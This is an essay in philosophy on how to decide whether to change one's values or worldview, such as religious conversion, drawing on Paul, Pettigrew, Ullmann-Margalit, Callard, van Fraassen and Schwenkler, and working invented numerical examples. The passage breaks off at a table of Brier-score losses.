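Paul proposes that we stop trying to value the unknown life and instead ask whether we want to discover it. McQueen (2017), in *Choosing to be changed*, quotes her as saying of parenthood that “you choose it in order to discover who you’ll become”. McQueen's example is Julia, a doctor from a small English town who is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. Julia can't know what the work would be like or how it would change her, but she knows whether she values new experiences and finding out how they change her. Paul thinks she can rationally decide on that basis whether to go.

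Bykvist agrees that if nothing else is at stake, it makes sense to eat a durian just to find out how it tastes. But he thinks it sounds frivolous to say the same about fighting in a war or having a child.

Bykvist and Stefánsson make the more serious objection that revelation doesn't help the only people who need it. Most people can assign probabilities to how much they would like a new life, so they can choose without appealing to revelation. The texture fetishist can't, because he can value only experiences whose feel he already knows. But he doesn't know how it feels to discover what parenthood is like, just as he doesn't know how parenthood feels. Bykvist, who has tasted Vegemite and become a parent, reports that the two discoveries felt quite different.

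Paul could say that past discoveries are similar enough to new ones to be a guide. Bykvist answers that parenthood also resembles earlier experiences in some ways, so if resemblance is enough for valuing the discovery, it should be enough for valuing the life. Alternatively, Paul could say that people value revelation simply because they want to know, not because of how it feels. That would make it a value like any other, which leads to a difficulty Villiger describes. Paul says an unknown subjective value might outweigh everything else about an outcome, so presumably it might outweigh the desire to know too.

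These objections seem decisive against revelation as a special solution. They leave Bykvist's more modest view that wanting to know is one reason among others, to be weighed against prudence and morality. That reason can still change the decision. On the woman's more pessimistic probabilities, the year in the community was worth 0. If she is curious enough to add 6 to every row, it is worth 6, and she should go.

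McQueen objects on moral grounds that "to discover what it would be like" isn't a satisfactory answer, at least on its own, when someone asks an expectant mother why she decided to have a child. It also isn't a good answer to a husband who asks why you married him. In one of Paul's examples, parents must decide whether their deaf child should have a cochlear implant, an electronic device that gives some hearing. McQueen reports Shupe's objection that what matters most is what the implant will be like for the child, and that the parents' interest in discovery is irrelevant. Shupe thinks Paul's other cases mostly escape this objection because they mainly affect the person choosing. McQueen disagrees, since a new career, a move abroad or a baby also affects partners and families. A religious conversion can also affect them.

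McQueen thinks Julia should ask what her identity as a doctor commits her to. If she cares about helping people in need, she has a reason to go to Syria, whatever being there turns out to be like. This is a good account of Julia's case, but for the sceptic it has the same drawback as Kauppinen's advice about commitments, since it favours staying as he is.

McQueen distinguishes a strong claim, that revelation is the only rational basis for a transformative choice, from a weak one, that it is the only basis for people who want to decide by what the experience would be like. Paul holds the weak claim, which gives her an answer to the moral objection. She accepts that a queen can rationally have a child because the throne needs an heir, and that moral considerations can be decisive, so she isn't recommending that anyone ignore their family. But this gives revelation a smaller role, and Bykvist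 doubts that many life-changing choices remain once one sets aside those in which morality or prudence matters.

The value of discovery also doesn't help people choose between two unfamiliar lives. A woman who could join either a Benedictine convent or a Zen monastery would make discoveries in both.

### Can curiosity be a reason to believe?

Suppose someone says that he believes in God because he wanted to find out what believing is like. He may have explained how he came to believe, but he hasn't given a reason to think that God exists, because a false creed would have satisfied his curiosity just as well. Wanting to find out what belief is like can be a reason to do something that might lead to belief, such as living in a religious community for a year, but it can't support the belief itself.

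A better kind of curiosity is wanting to know whether the belief is true. The believer in Blanchard and Paul's example appeals to this when he tells the sceptic that evidence will come to those who practise. That would be a good reason for the sceptic to try a year of prayer, provided the year is a real test. Suppose he thinks the year would convince him with probability 0.9 whether or not God exists, because living among believers has that effect on people. Then becoming convinced is no evidence either way. If his credence was 0.1 when he arrived, conditionalizing on having been convinced should leave it at 0.1, although by then he will feel sure. Before he goes, he should ask how likely he would be to come home unconvinced if there were no God.

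## Whose values should count, those held before the change or after it?

Like the human who could become a vampire, the sceptic may find that his present and later values conflict, even if he knows exactly what a converted life would be like. The numbers are invented:

| Who is judging | Converted life | Present life |
|---|---|---|
| The sceptic now | 2 | 6 |
| The sceptic later, if he converts | 9 | |
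| The sceptic later, if he stays as he is | | 6 |

He should stay as he is if his present values count, but he should convert if the values he would hold later count, because he would then be living a life he rates at 9 instead of one he rates at 6.

### Counting only present values

Villiger notes that under standard decision theory, people should act on their current preferences. Pettigrew's post for Oxford University Press gives an example of how this can go wrong. In it, someone offers him a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid when he turns 80. He loves Disney World now, so by his present values he should pay a lot for the pass, but he expects that at 80 he will care very little for the rides.

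Arguably, his values stay the same in this case, because he wants to enjoy himself at every age and only the things he enjoys will change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of the book published the following year, accepts this for theme parks and ice cream but not for deeper changes. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but she knows that police recruits tend to become more conformist and that she would probably come to like the job slightly better than she would like conservation.

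If only present values count, Aneri should never join the police, and the sceptic should never convert, even if his later self would rate the converted life at 900. Pettigrew calls this view parochialism. It is hard to defend because people don't choose the values they start with. Mortimer (2025) points out that the values people use to shape themselves ultimately come from arbitrary circumstances. Under parochialism, a man raised in a narrow sect would have to stay in it as long as he held the sect's values.

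The rule allows some changes. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and has no time for jokes, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. His present values give him a reason to spend time with a more light-hearted friend. An unbeliever who wishes he had faith is in a similar position, but the sceptic has no such wish.

A defender of present values could also say that people care now about what they will want later. Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* discusses Derek Parfit's complaint that desire-based theories of reasons can't explain why future reasons should matter now. If a person happens to care about his later self, such a theory can take that into account, but it doesn't determine how much he ought to care.

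### Counting only later values

The opposite rule is to judge each life by the values one would have while living it. By this rule, Aneri should join the police, however much she would have to change. Pettigrew objects that someone who would accept any change of values in order to be better satisfied afterwards hardly counts as valuing anything now. The rule also implies that the patient should have the lobotomy if it would leave them contented enough.

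The same problem affects one test for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. A nudge passes if the person approves of it afterwards. Pettigrew discusses Paul and Cass Sunstein's worry that someone may approve only because the nudge changed her values.

Parfit's example of a young Russian makes later values look even less authoritative. A nineteenth-century socialist nobleman will inherit large estates, and he means to give the land to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals as he ages, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should “think that I cease to exist”. Years later he has become a conservative and asks her to revoke the document.

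Parfit thinks she should refuse. Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, so Parfit needs to explain why the husband can't. His explanation is that the older man is, in a morally important sense, not the person she made the promise to. (Chan uses a similar idea to question whether an unbeliever would himself receive the benefits of Pascal's wager.)

But sympathy for the young man's politics may be affecting our judgement. Suppose a young reactionary had made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and he then became a socialist. It is much less clear that she should hold him to his earlier wishes. The original example shows that later values don't automatically take priority, but it doesn't show that earlier ones do.

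### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often argue for a choice by saying that they will be glad they made it. This seems sensible when someone is deciding whether to go for a run. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks why the same reasoning seems so bad in other cases. Pettigrew discusses one such case, in which Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. Waiting three months would remove that risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, since waiting would have meant having a different child.

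Harman and Pettigrew agree that Deborah should wait. Pettigrew argues that her later gladness doesn't favour either choice, because she would be just as glad to have had the other child. Her present values favour waiting, because she would much rather have a child without the risk. Unlike Harman, Pettigrew thinks the reasoning about the run is incomplete. The runner should compare how much he will value the evening if he runs with how much he will value it if he stays in and watches a film, which is different from asking whether he will prefer the run once he has been for it.

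Another of Pettigrew's examples makes the difference clear. A diner can choose between two pills, each followed by a dessert. The first pill makes him love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and he then gets the sorbet. The second makes him hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and he then gets the ice cream. He will be glad he got his dessert rather than the other one only if he takes the second pill, but he should obviously take the first.

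The sceptic could well be glad whichever way he chose. If he converted, he would be relieved to have found God, and if he didn't, he would be relieved not to have fooled himself. Expecting to be glad later therefore gives him no reason to choose one life over the other.

### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Pettigrew proposes a compromise. He treats a person as something like a company whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self as the chief executive who decides for them all. To value a life, the present self takes a weighted average of the values that each self in that life would give it.

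If the sceptic gives his later self a weight of *w* and his present self the rest, the converted life is worth

2(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 2 + 7*w*.

His present life is worth 6 whatever the weights, because both selves rate it 6. Conversion is worth more if 2 + 7*w* is greater than 6, so *w* must be greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, conversion is worth 5.5, so he should stay as he is.

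Counting the values of past selves can change the result. Suppose a lapsed Catholic has the sceptic's present and future values, but when she was devout she gave the religious life 9 and the secular one 1. She gives her past, present and future selves weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Returning to the faith is then worth 1.8 + 1 + 2.7 = 5.5, and staying away is worth 0.2 + 3 + 1.8 = 5. She should go back, even though her future self has a weight of only 0.3.

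Many philosophers think past values shouldn't count at all. Richard Brandt says it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Parfit and James Griffin challenge this view with the case of a lifelong atheist who is frightened on his deathbed and wants a priest. If it seems wrong for him to call one, that may be because his past values still matter. Pettigrew thinks it more likely that the man's values haven't changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. He compares the man with Brenda, an atheist who is converted by seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* and fatally injured on the way home, and whom nobody would fault for calling a priest.

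Pettigrew himself appeals to sacrifice to argue that past values should count. A young woman may reasonably go to university partly because her late grandmother, who gave up a great deal for her education, wanted her to. He thinks people can similarly give weight to the values of an earlier self whose sacrifices have benefited them.

### What fixes the weights

Giving every self equal weight makes the answer depend on age, which seems odd, even if equal weights might seem fair. A thirty-year-old who expects to live to eighty would give 50/80, or 0.625, of the total weight to the years ahead. If her earlier selves shared her present values and she faced the sceptic's choice, then under equal weights she should convert. A fifty-year-old in the same position would give the years ahead only 0.375, so he should not.

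Weighting past, present and future values equally also makes it too easy to justify giving in to oppression. Pettigrew imagines an activist who can either make her oppressive society slightly freer or train herself to approve of it. Suppose her past and present selves rate the oppressive society at 2, her future self would rate it at 15 if she learned to approve of it, and all her selves would rate the freer society at 6. With equal weights, giving in is worth (2 + 2 + 15)/3, or about 6.3, which is more than the 6 for resisting.

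Pettigrew gives more weight to selves closely connected to the present one, an idea he takes from Parfit. Besides past sacrifices, he considers shared memories and beliefs, which usually fade with time, and shared values. A later self with very different values gets less weight, which stops a fanatical later self from deciding the choice just because he feels strongly. If the converted sceptic rated his new life at 90, that later self would need a weight of only 4/88, or about 0.05, to justify conversion, but a self with such extreme values might get less.

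This brings back some of the parochialism that the compromise was meant to avoid, since the more a change would alter someone's values, the less weight their later self gets. Pettigrew admits this danger in his post. In the book he says that rationality places few limits on the weights, and he offers considerations for setting them rather than a formula. Two sceptics with the same values could therefore make opposite choices without either being irrational. The method can still show someone that their choice depends on whether their later self deserves more than 4/7 of the weight, but they have to decide that for themselves.

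### Putting two selves on one scale

The calculation also assumes that the convert's 9 and the sceptic's 6 are on the same scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures values by choices between gambles, but it doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the scale. If all the convert's numbers were doubled, they would represent his preferences equally well, but his 9 would become 18 and the weight needed for conversion would fall from 4/7 to 1/4.

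One suggestion is to score every self's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1. Pettigrew replies that a man who kept imagining worse tortures would then count as valuing a lemon ice cream more and more, because the bottom of his scale would keep dropping. Another suggestion is to imagine being each self in turn and ask which would be better off, but Paul denies that people can imagine a transformed self well enough to make this comparison.

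Pettigrew prefers a method he calls matching intervals. Suppose the convert remembers rating a religious life 2 and a brilliant secular career 9. If he judges that the religious life has risen in value for him by as much as the old gap between the two, it has risen by 7 and is now worth 9 on his old scale. A second such comparison, for another outcome, fixes the zero and the unit of his new scale relative to the old one.

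This seems workable for someone who remembers his old values clearly. But the sceptic has to choose before he converts, so he can only guess what he would say afterwards. Some converts can no longer see things as they did before, so their comparisons may be unreliable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as further evidence that such comparisons are difficult.

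### Is the later self someone else?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul's main objection in her 2022 review of Pettigrew's book is that his method treats a future self as a third party, when the person choosing is supposed to be choosing her own future. The sceptic wants to know whether he has reason to become the convert, and giving the convert a fair hearing, as he might a colleague on a committee, doesn't make the convert's satisfaction his own.

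The objection is strong if Pettigrew's rule is meant to describe self-interest, but weaker if the rule is meant only as a reasonable way to decide. People save for an old age they can hardly imagine, and this would be reasonable even if they thought of their older selves as strangers who depended on them.

R. A. Briggs suggested an alternative in 2015. According to the encyclopedia, Briggs privileges a person's actual preferences over those she would have had if things had gone differently, but doesn't privilege her present preferences over her future ones. This suits the Russian, who holds both sets of values at different times in his life, so neither can be ignored. It is harder to apply to the sceptic, because a convert's preferences will be among his actual ones only if he converts, so he can't find out which preferences to privilege until he has decided.

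### Values can be shared out, but facts cannot

Pettigrew combines the values of a person's different selves but uses only her present credences, so long as they are rational and take account of what she knows about her credences at other times. He explains why with the example of someone who decides for a group. The other members can complain if she considers only her own values. But they all want to be right about the facts, so they have no complaint if she takes their estimates into account and then relies on her own best estimate.

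This matters to the sceptic because the convert's rating of 9 may partly reflect a belief. Suppose the convert cares a great deal about whether his faith is true. He would rate a religious life at 10 if God exists and 0 if not, and his credence that God exists is 0.9, so he rates it 9 overall. The sceptic's credence is 0.1. If the sceptic accepts the convert's values but keeps his own credence, the converted life is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, and no weighting makes conversion the better choice. If the convert mainly values the singing and the company, the rating may still be 9 at the sceptic's credence.

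A compromise between the two sets of values can be fair, since each self has a life to live and neither need be mistaken. This reasoning doesn't carry over to belief in God, because God either exists or doesn't. Suppose a sceptic has a credence of 0.1 that God exists and expects a year among believers to raise it to 0.9. If the year would convince him whether or not God exists, and 0.1 is what his evidence supports, moving to 0.5 now would just make him less accurate. If he expects to discover new evidence during the year, he should ask how good it is likely to be, though the answer may depend on whether he uses his current epistemic standards or those he would have after converting.

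## Do people choose a worldview, convert to it or drift into it?

So far the sceptic has had to choose between two lives, with reasons on each side. Many people who change their worldview wouldn't describe the change that way. Some say they had no choice, and others can't say when it happened. Edna Ullmann-Margalit called these three ways of changing one's life opting, converting and drifting.

### What makes a decision big

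Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) opens with Newton's laws, which hold for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. She suggests that decision theory has similar limits. An earlier version of the essay, *Opting* (1984–85), illustrates small decisions with a bowl of identical sweets. Someone who may take only one has no reason to prefer any of them, and so just picks one.

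Opting is at the other end of the scale and has four features:

1. The decision is likely to change the core of a person's beliefs and values.
2. She can't go back, or only at a prohibitive cost.
3. She knows that she has a real choice, and that it will change her irrevocably.
4. The life she turns down stays with her as a "shadow presence", against which she may measure the life she chose.

Her examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and the Zionist pioneers of the 1920s, who left everything behind to become the New Jews of their ideals. She excludes decisions that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war.

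These decisions are hard for decision theory because they change a person's "rationality base", Ullmann-Margalit's term for the beliefs and values people use to judge what is rational to do. Conditionalization covers ordinary learning, but these decisions can also change how someone assigns credences and values in the first place, including what they notice and treat as evidence. They can't know in advance what their new base will be, so they have to choose using the old one.

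Ullmann-Margalit says only that the usual idea of an optimal choice doesn't fit these decisions, not that opters are irrational. She distinguishes optimal choices from merely reasonable ones, and suggests that one way to choose reasonably is to break the decision into smaller, reversible steps. A woman unsure about marrying a man could live with him first, and an academic offered a chair abroad could teach there for a term.

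In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) replies that ordinary theories of rational choice can deal with opting. Hardly anyone keeps the same values for life, and under these theories, people should already act on their present preferences after considering how those may change. Someone who wants to stay childless for the sake of her career might learn that many reluctant parents end up delighted. She may then decide to risk having a child or, if she most fears deluding herself, become more determined not to.

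Chang's advice is usable, but it is a version of the rule that only present values count and has the same drawback. Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 essay describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring like his friends who had them. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy. He had predicted the change correctly, so his problem was disapproval of the person he would become rather than ignorance, and once he had changed, he approved of himself.

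In *Deciding to Opt*, Sunstein (2023) suggests that such a man ask which choice would make his life better, instead of which would satisfy his preferences. He counts pleasure, purpose and "psychological richness" (varied experiences that may challenge one's values) as relevant. This helps with the boring father, who was at least happy, but it helps less with a change of worldview, because a monk and an atheist may disagree about what a good life is.

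### Having no choice

Converting, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, also changes the core of a person's life, and the person knows it. But the convert feels compelled and doesn't believe he is choosing between viable alternatives. Afterwards he sees his old life as wrong or wicked, whereas an opter may still respect the life she gave up. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was a convert in this sense when he went to live as a peasant, as were the Apostles when they left their families to follow Jesus.

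An observer can't tell from the act alone whether someone chose a worldview, converted to it or drifted into it. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler formally became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, so each was either opting or making an ordinary decision, not converting. Converting also doesn't have to involve religion, since Ullmann-Margalit counts conversions to communism and away from it.

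She thinks that causes and motives, rather than reasons, usually drive conversion, so she places it outside the study of decision-making. But feeling compelled to believe something doesn't show that someone lacks reasons for it. A mathematician who follows a proof also feels compelled to accept its conclusion. We can still assess whether the event that changed a convert's mind was good evidence for his new beliefs, and we can assess what he does next.

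In *Changing one's mind*, Ben-Menahem (2020) writes that people who lose faith in communism or in life on a kibbutz usually first find that it leads to results they dislike, and only then question its foundations. She adds, following the philosopher Hili Razinsky, that people often half doubt what they believe, so a radical change may strengthen a doubt they have had for years.

The feeling of having no choice can also mislead. Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people find opting so difficult that they sometimes arrange for one alternative to look inevitable. Someone who does this would sincerely report a conversion, although she had avoided a decision.

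### Small steps

A person who drifts knows that she is making decisions but doesn't realise that any of them is big. She can see only in retrospect that a series of small steps settled the course of her life. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people can end up locked into a marriage or a career without ever having definitely decided on it. They also report a study that found the same of many criminal careers. Ullmann-Margalit's literary example is Effi Briest, the heroine of Theodor Fontane's novel, who drifts into a brief affair with catastrophic consequences, whereas Anna Karenina opts for her affair.

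Each step in a drift can be reasonable. It makes sense to accept a friend's invitation to dinner, and to go again if the company was good. The fair criticism of a drifter is usually that she failed to notice where the steps were leading. Sometimes she had no way of knowing, but Ullmann-Margalit thinks a drifter who ignores what an informed observer could see may be deceiving herself.

Drifting can look just like the small-step strategy. Two women may each live with a man and then marry him, but one knows while living with him that she has a big decision to make and is collecting evidence for it, while the other ends up married because they already lived together.

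### Working towards a value

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who change gradually and on purpose, such as a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to love classical music. She can't yet act on the value of the music, because she can't hear most of that value. A good grade isn't her only aim either, since she might get one in an easier class. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a better reason that she expects to grasp later. The student may have to promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony, but she would be disappointed if she still needed the chocolate five years later.

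Callard objects to treating something like becoming a parent as a single choice between an old self and a new one. On her view, people come to care about such things over a long period, and much of the work comes after any decision. An aspirant can start before she fully values the new life, as long as she sees that it has something in it she doesn't yet appreciate.

Aspiration is as gradual as drifting, but an aspirant, unlike a drifter, has a view about where she is going, tries to get there and corrects herself on the way. That seems enough to make aspiration a fourth mode rather than a rational form of drifting. A person can also move from drifting to aspiring. Someone might go to church for months because she likes her neighbours, then realise that she wants to understand what they see in it, and start going for that reason.

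Aspiration is easier to justify for values than for beliefs. Experienced listeners generally agree that there is something in Beethoven to appreciate, so the student has good reason to think that she is failing to grasp it. The sceptic has no such reason to think that he merely fails to appreciate God, because God's existence is what is in dispute. He can aspire to understand religious life better, but if he aspires to believe, he has already assumed that the believers are right. A recruit to a cult could also describe her doubts as a failure to understand and expect to see the point later.

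### How sudden conversions are

In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), William James allowed that conversion could be gradual or sudden, but his most memorable cases are sudden. In one, Alphonse Ratisbonne, a French Jew with no religious belief, walked into a church in Rome in 1842, had a vision of the Virgin Mary and came out a Catholic. But a devout friend had already been trying to convert him, and had persuaded him to wear a religious medal and copy out a prayer. James thought that sudden conversions often complete a change that has been developing outside the person's awareness. If so, they seem sudden partly because the convert notices the change late.

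James argued from personal documents, which can't show how common sudden conversion is because he chose them partly for being striking. Surveys suggest that it is less common than gradual conversion. John Finney's *Finding Faith Today* (1992) reported on about 500 adults in England who had recently made a public profession of faith, and roughly two-thirds of them described the process as gradual. A 1992 study of born-again Christians by Richard Dixon, Roger Lowery and Lloyd Jones also found that most had converted gradually, which is more surprising because being "born again" sounds like something that happens on a particular day.

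These studies rely on what converts remember, and their churches may have taught them what a conversion should be like. James quotes the eighteenth-century preacher Jonathan Edwards on how converts unknowingly fit their experiences to the pattern their community expects. In churches that prize a dramatic moment, this should lead people to report too many sudden conversions, so the finding that most conversions are gradual is probably correct.

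### Felt tension and personal bonds

The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark offered an explanation of how the gradual process works in *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965). They spent time with a small group on the American west coast, an early branch of what became known as the Unification Church, and compared people who joined with people who came into contact with it but didn't join. They proposed seven conditions that together lead to full conversion. The person

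1. feels lasting and acute tension in her life;
2. tends to see problems in religious terms;
3. thinks of herself as a religious seeker;
4. meets the group at a turning point, such as a lost job or a move;
5. forms a close bond with one or more members;
6. has few or weak ties to people outside; and
7. interacts intensively with the group.

They thought the first six were enough for someone to profess the belief, and that the seventh turned her into a member who acted on it.

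Researchers who tested Lofland and Stark's model found much better support for the role of social bonds than for the role of tension. Max Heirich (1977) compared about 150 Catholics who had joined a Pentecostal movement with a similar number who hadn't. Stress was common in both groups, so it couldn't explain much about who joined. Lofland and Stark had no such comparison group, and anyone who looks only at converts is likely to find troubles in their past.

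David Snow and Cynthia Phillips (1980) tested all seven conditions on American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, using fieldwork, interviews and hundreds of published testimonies. Only personal bonds and intensive interaction were well supported. Many converts described earlier tension, but Snow and Phillips pointed out that a new worldview can teach people to see their old lives as troubled. Arthur Greil and David Rudy (1984) reviewed ten case studies of different groups and also found the widest support for personal bonds and intensive interaction.

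People often adopt a worldview after becoming friends with people who hold it. Whether that makes the belief less trustworthy depends partly on whether those friends also gave them reasons for it.

### When the decision comes late

If most conversions are gradual, Paul's picture of a person who stands before an unknown life and must choose it or refuse it fits fewer of them. Suppose a woman gets to know a religious community in stages, and her values change slightly at each one. The numbers are invented:

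| Her values | No contact | Occasional visits | Weekly services | Living there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before her first visit | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| After some visits | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| After a year of services | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

At every stage the next step is worth 1 more to her than staying where she is. After a year of weekly services, she also knows fairly well what living in the community would be like, so she largely avoids the problem of valuing an outcome she can't imagine.

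Her earlier and later values still conflict. By the values she started with, living there is worth 1 and having no contact is worth 6. She has ended up with a life she would have refused at the outset, though she never took a step she thought was a mistake. The numbers would be the same whether she had been well educated or gradually indoctrinated.

When the community finally asks her to move in, she may deliberate carefully and choose rationally by the values she has then, but most of the change has already happened. If she wants to judge the change by her original outlook, she has to do it earlier, when she is only deciding whether to go to another dinner. Ullmann-Margalit's small steps help only if she asks from time to time where they are leading and can still turn back. Each step may have been reversible when she took it, but the whole series no longer is once she has given up her flat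 and lost touch with her old friends.

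## Should a change of epistemic standards be judged by the old standards or the new?

The woman who moves into the religious community may have changed her epistemic standards as gradually as her values. Before her first visit, she would have put a sudden sense of God's presence down to tiredness, but after a year of services she counts it as evidence. This is gullible by her old standards, but by her new ones she was closed-minded to dismiss such experiences.

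Bas van Fraassen's *The Empirical Stance* (2002) raises the same problem about science. Van Fraassen starts from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which one framework for research replaces another. According to Religion Online's *Paradigms in Science*, Kuhn held that the criteria for assessing theories are part of the framework, and he called a change of framework a "conversion".

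In a passage quoted in Kindi's *The Challenge of Scientific Revolutions* (2011), van Fraassen writes that before a scientific revolution, the new theory can look “literally absurd, incoherent, inconsistent, obviously false”, or even meaningless. Afterwards, scientists think the change was obviously rational. Textbooks explain that Newton missed relativity because he read more into his results than they contained, but the people who give this explanation already accept Einstein's theory. Van Fraassen asks how it could have been rational to adopt the theory while it still seemed absurd.

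He answers that emotion bridges the gap. He takes the idea from Jean-Paul Sartre, who thought that when people can't cope with the world as they see it, emotion changes how they see it. Someone who becomes angry with a friend comes to see the friend's behaviour as unjust, and seeing it that way is inseparable from being angry. Similarly, a scientist who despairs of her failing theory might begin to take seriously a rival theory she had thought ridiculous.

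Kindi replies that this may explain how people change their minds, but it doesn't justify the change. Sartre himself called the behaviour that emotion produces irrational, and compared emotion to magic. After the philosopher Ernan McMullin questioned whether the history fitted van Fraassen's account, van Fraassen admitted that he had never asked whether Galileo's contemporaries felt such despair. Kindi's objection is at least as strong for religion, since despair can make a cult look sensible too.

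Van Fraassen concludes that people can't rationally choose to change their epistemic standards if "rational" means "rational by the lights we have beforehand". Schwenkler quotes this conclusion and tries to resist it.

### Four policies that don't work

Suppose someone who believes that eating meat is wrong is about to hear an argument, or have an experience, that could well change her mind. She wants her beliefs to be true, but she would approve of the change afterwards whether she had learned something or been manipulated. This is the puzzle of doxastic transformation, and Schwenkler considers four ways of dealing with it.

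She could "Stand Pat", reasoning that because her belief is true, anything that might make her give it up is to that extent bad. She might still take the risk for something else, such as money, a friend's company or many true beliefs on other subjects. But the more central a belief is to her life, the fewer things could outweigh losing it, until the loss looks like a kind of personal extinction. As a general policy, this would stop people from learning about the things that matter most to them.

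The opposite policy, "Risk It", is to be open to everything and trust that one will end up believing the truth. Schwenkler thinks people aren't good enough at reasoning for this. A false belief can seem reasonable, just as a straight stick looks bent in water, and he borrows the philosopher Sarah Paul's term "epistemic temptation" for such situations. A woman who knows that charismatic speakers sway her has a reason to avoid them, and she can see this without assuming that her present opinions are true.

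The obvious compromise, "Proceed With Caution", is to go to the meeting with one's guard up, but this can fail in two ways. People let their guard down, and when they don't, they often judge what they hear by the very beliefs in question. A fundamentalist who attends every biology lecture and rejects whatever conflicts with his creed is being cautious, but he has no chance of learning where his creed is wrong.

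The remaining answer is "It Depends", but it is hard to say on what. Having good grounds for a belief may not be the right test of whether people may protect it, because a conspiracy theorist can produce any number of grounds for his theory, while most people would struggle to justify their belief in human dignity, which they seem right to protect. Another possible test is whether the process would teach them something or merely manipulate them, but their answer may depend on the beliefs at stake. An atheist invited to an emotional religious revival will say that it works by something like hallucination, and a fundamentalist considering a course on evolution will say that human reason is too corrupt to understand creation. Both would judge the process differently once it had changed them. If they set aside every belief at stake, they may have too little left to judge it with.

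### Reasoning from what one knows

Schwenkler answers that people may reason from what they know but not from what they merely believe. He explains the difference with a woman who hurries home because she believes she left the stove on, when in fact she turned it off and forgot. Her belief explains why she goes home, but the stove's being on can't explain it, because the stove is off. If someone else has since turned it back on, her belief is true by luck, but the stove's being on still isn't why she goes home. On Schwenkler's view, that fact can be her reason only if she knows it.

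This gives two ways of arguing against an experience:

- (K) P is true, so I should avoid this experience, because it would make me believe that P is false.
- (B) I believe P, so I should avoid this experience, because it would make me believe that P is false.

Schwenkler thinks that (K) can be good reasoning and that (B) doesn't provide the same justification. A researcher who knows that an extremist ideology is false can reasonably decline to immerse herself in its propaganda for fear of losing touch with the facts. A man who refuses to read mainstream newspapers because he believes globalists control them can't justify his refusal this way, even if some of his opinions happen to be true.

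The same idea applies to methods. Someone who has no idea how old the Earth is might have to choose between a course in geology and a course that interprets ancient myths literally. If the myths are right, she will have underrated them as a source of information. But she knows careful study of public evidence is a good way to learn such things, and she doesn't have to set that knowledge aside to seem neutral.

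The difficulty is that a dogmatist also thinks he knows. The fundamentalist who avoids the biology course would sincerely say that he is reasoning from the fact that God created each species separately. He can't tell from his own perspective that he is using (B).

Schwenkler has three replies. First, any rule faces a version of this problem, even the rule of acting on one's beliefs, because people can be wrong about what they believe. Second, someone can know a thing without knowing that she knows it, so (K) doesn't require her to first confirm that she knows it. Third, he set out to explain how refusing a conversion on such grounds could ever be rational, and he never promised a method for recognising when it is.

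These replies are fair, but they don't much help the sceptic decide whether to trust his standards. He is entitled to rely on those standards if they amount to knowledge, but he will probably rely on them just as confidently if they don't.

(K) is also dangerous for people who do know. If P is true, all evidence against it is misleading, so they seem entitled to avoid all of it. Saul Kripke raised this as a puzzle about knowledge in general. But a woman who knows that her train leaves at noon should still listen when the station announces a change. Schwenkler accepts that a reader who knew his chapter was wrong could count the risk of being persuaded as a reason to put it down. That seems too generous to the reader. (K) is more convincing when applied to months of propaganda, which can wear people down without giving them reasons, than to an argument they can check.

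The theory does help people who realise that they don't know. The sceptic with a credence of 0.1 that God exists isn't claiming to know that there is no God, so he can't appeal to (K). Schwenkler says that argument is a way of learning how things are, so an atheist in this position has good reason to engage with philosophical arguments for God but no such reason to join a manipulative cult. This supports the sceptic's willingness to read natural theology. It doesn't settle whether he should try prayer, because he and the believer disagree about whether prayer is a way of learning.

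Schwenkler began the project convinced, for broadly religious reasons, that nobody could be so trapped in a false worldview that she had no rational way to choose something better. To his disappointment, he now thinks this can happen. What a person can rationally do depends on what she knows, and someone with a radically false worldview may know too little to tell which experiences would improve it. She can then rationally choose the right experience only for some other reason, such as a loved one's invitation.

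### Testing and leaping in numbers

If someone has credences rather than settled beliefs, we can calculate what his present standards recommend. One method uses the Brier score, which measures how far a credence is from the truth. A credence of *x* in a claim H scores (1 − *x*)² if H is true and *x*² if H is false. Scores therefore range from 0 for a perfectly accurate credence to 1 for a completely wrong one.

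Suppose the sceptic's credence in H is 0.1. He could keep it, or jump to 0.6 without new evidence. Or he could take a test that is positive 90% of the time if H is true and 10% of the time if H is false, and then conditionalize on the result.

| What he does | Loss if H is true | Loss if H is false | Expected loss at credence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Jumps to 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
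| Takes the test | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.055 |

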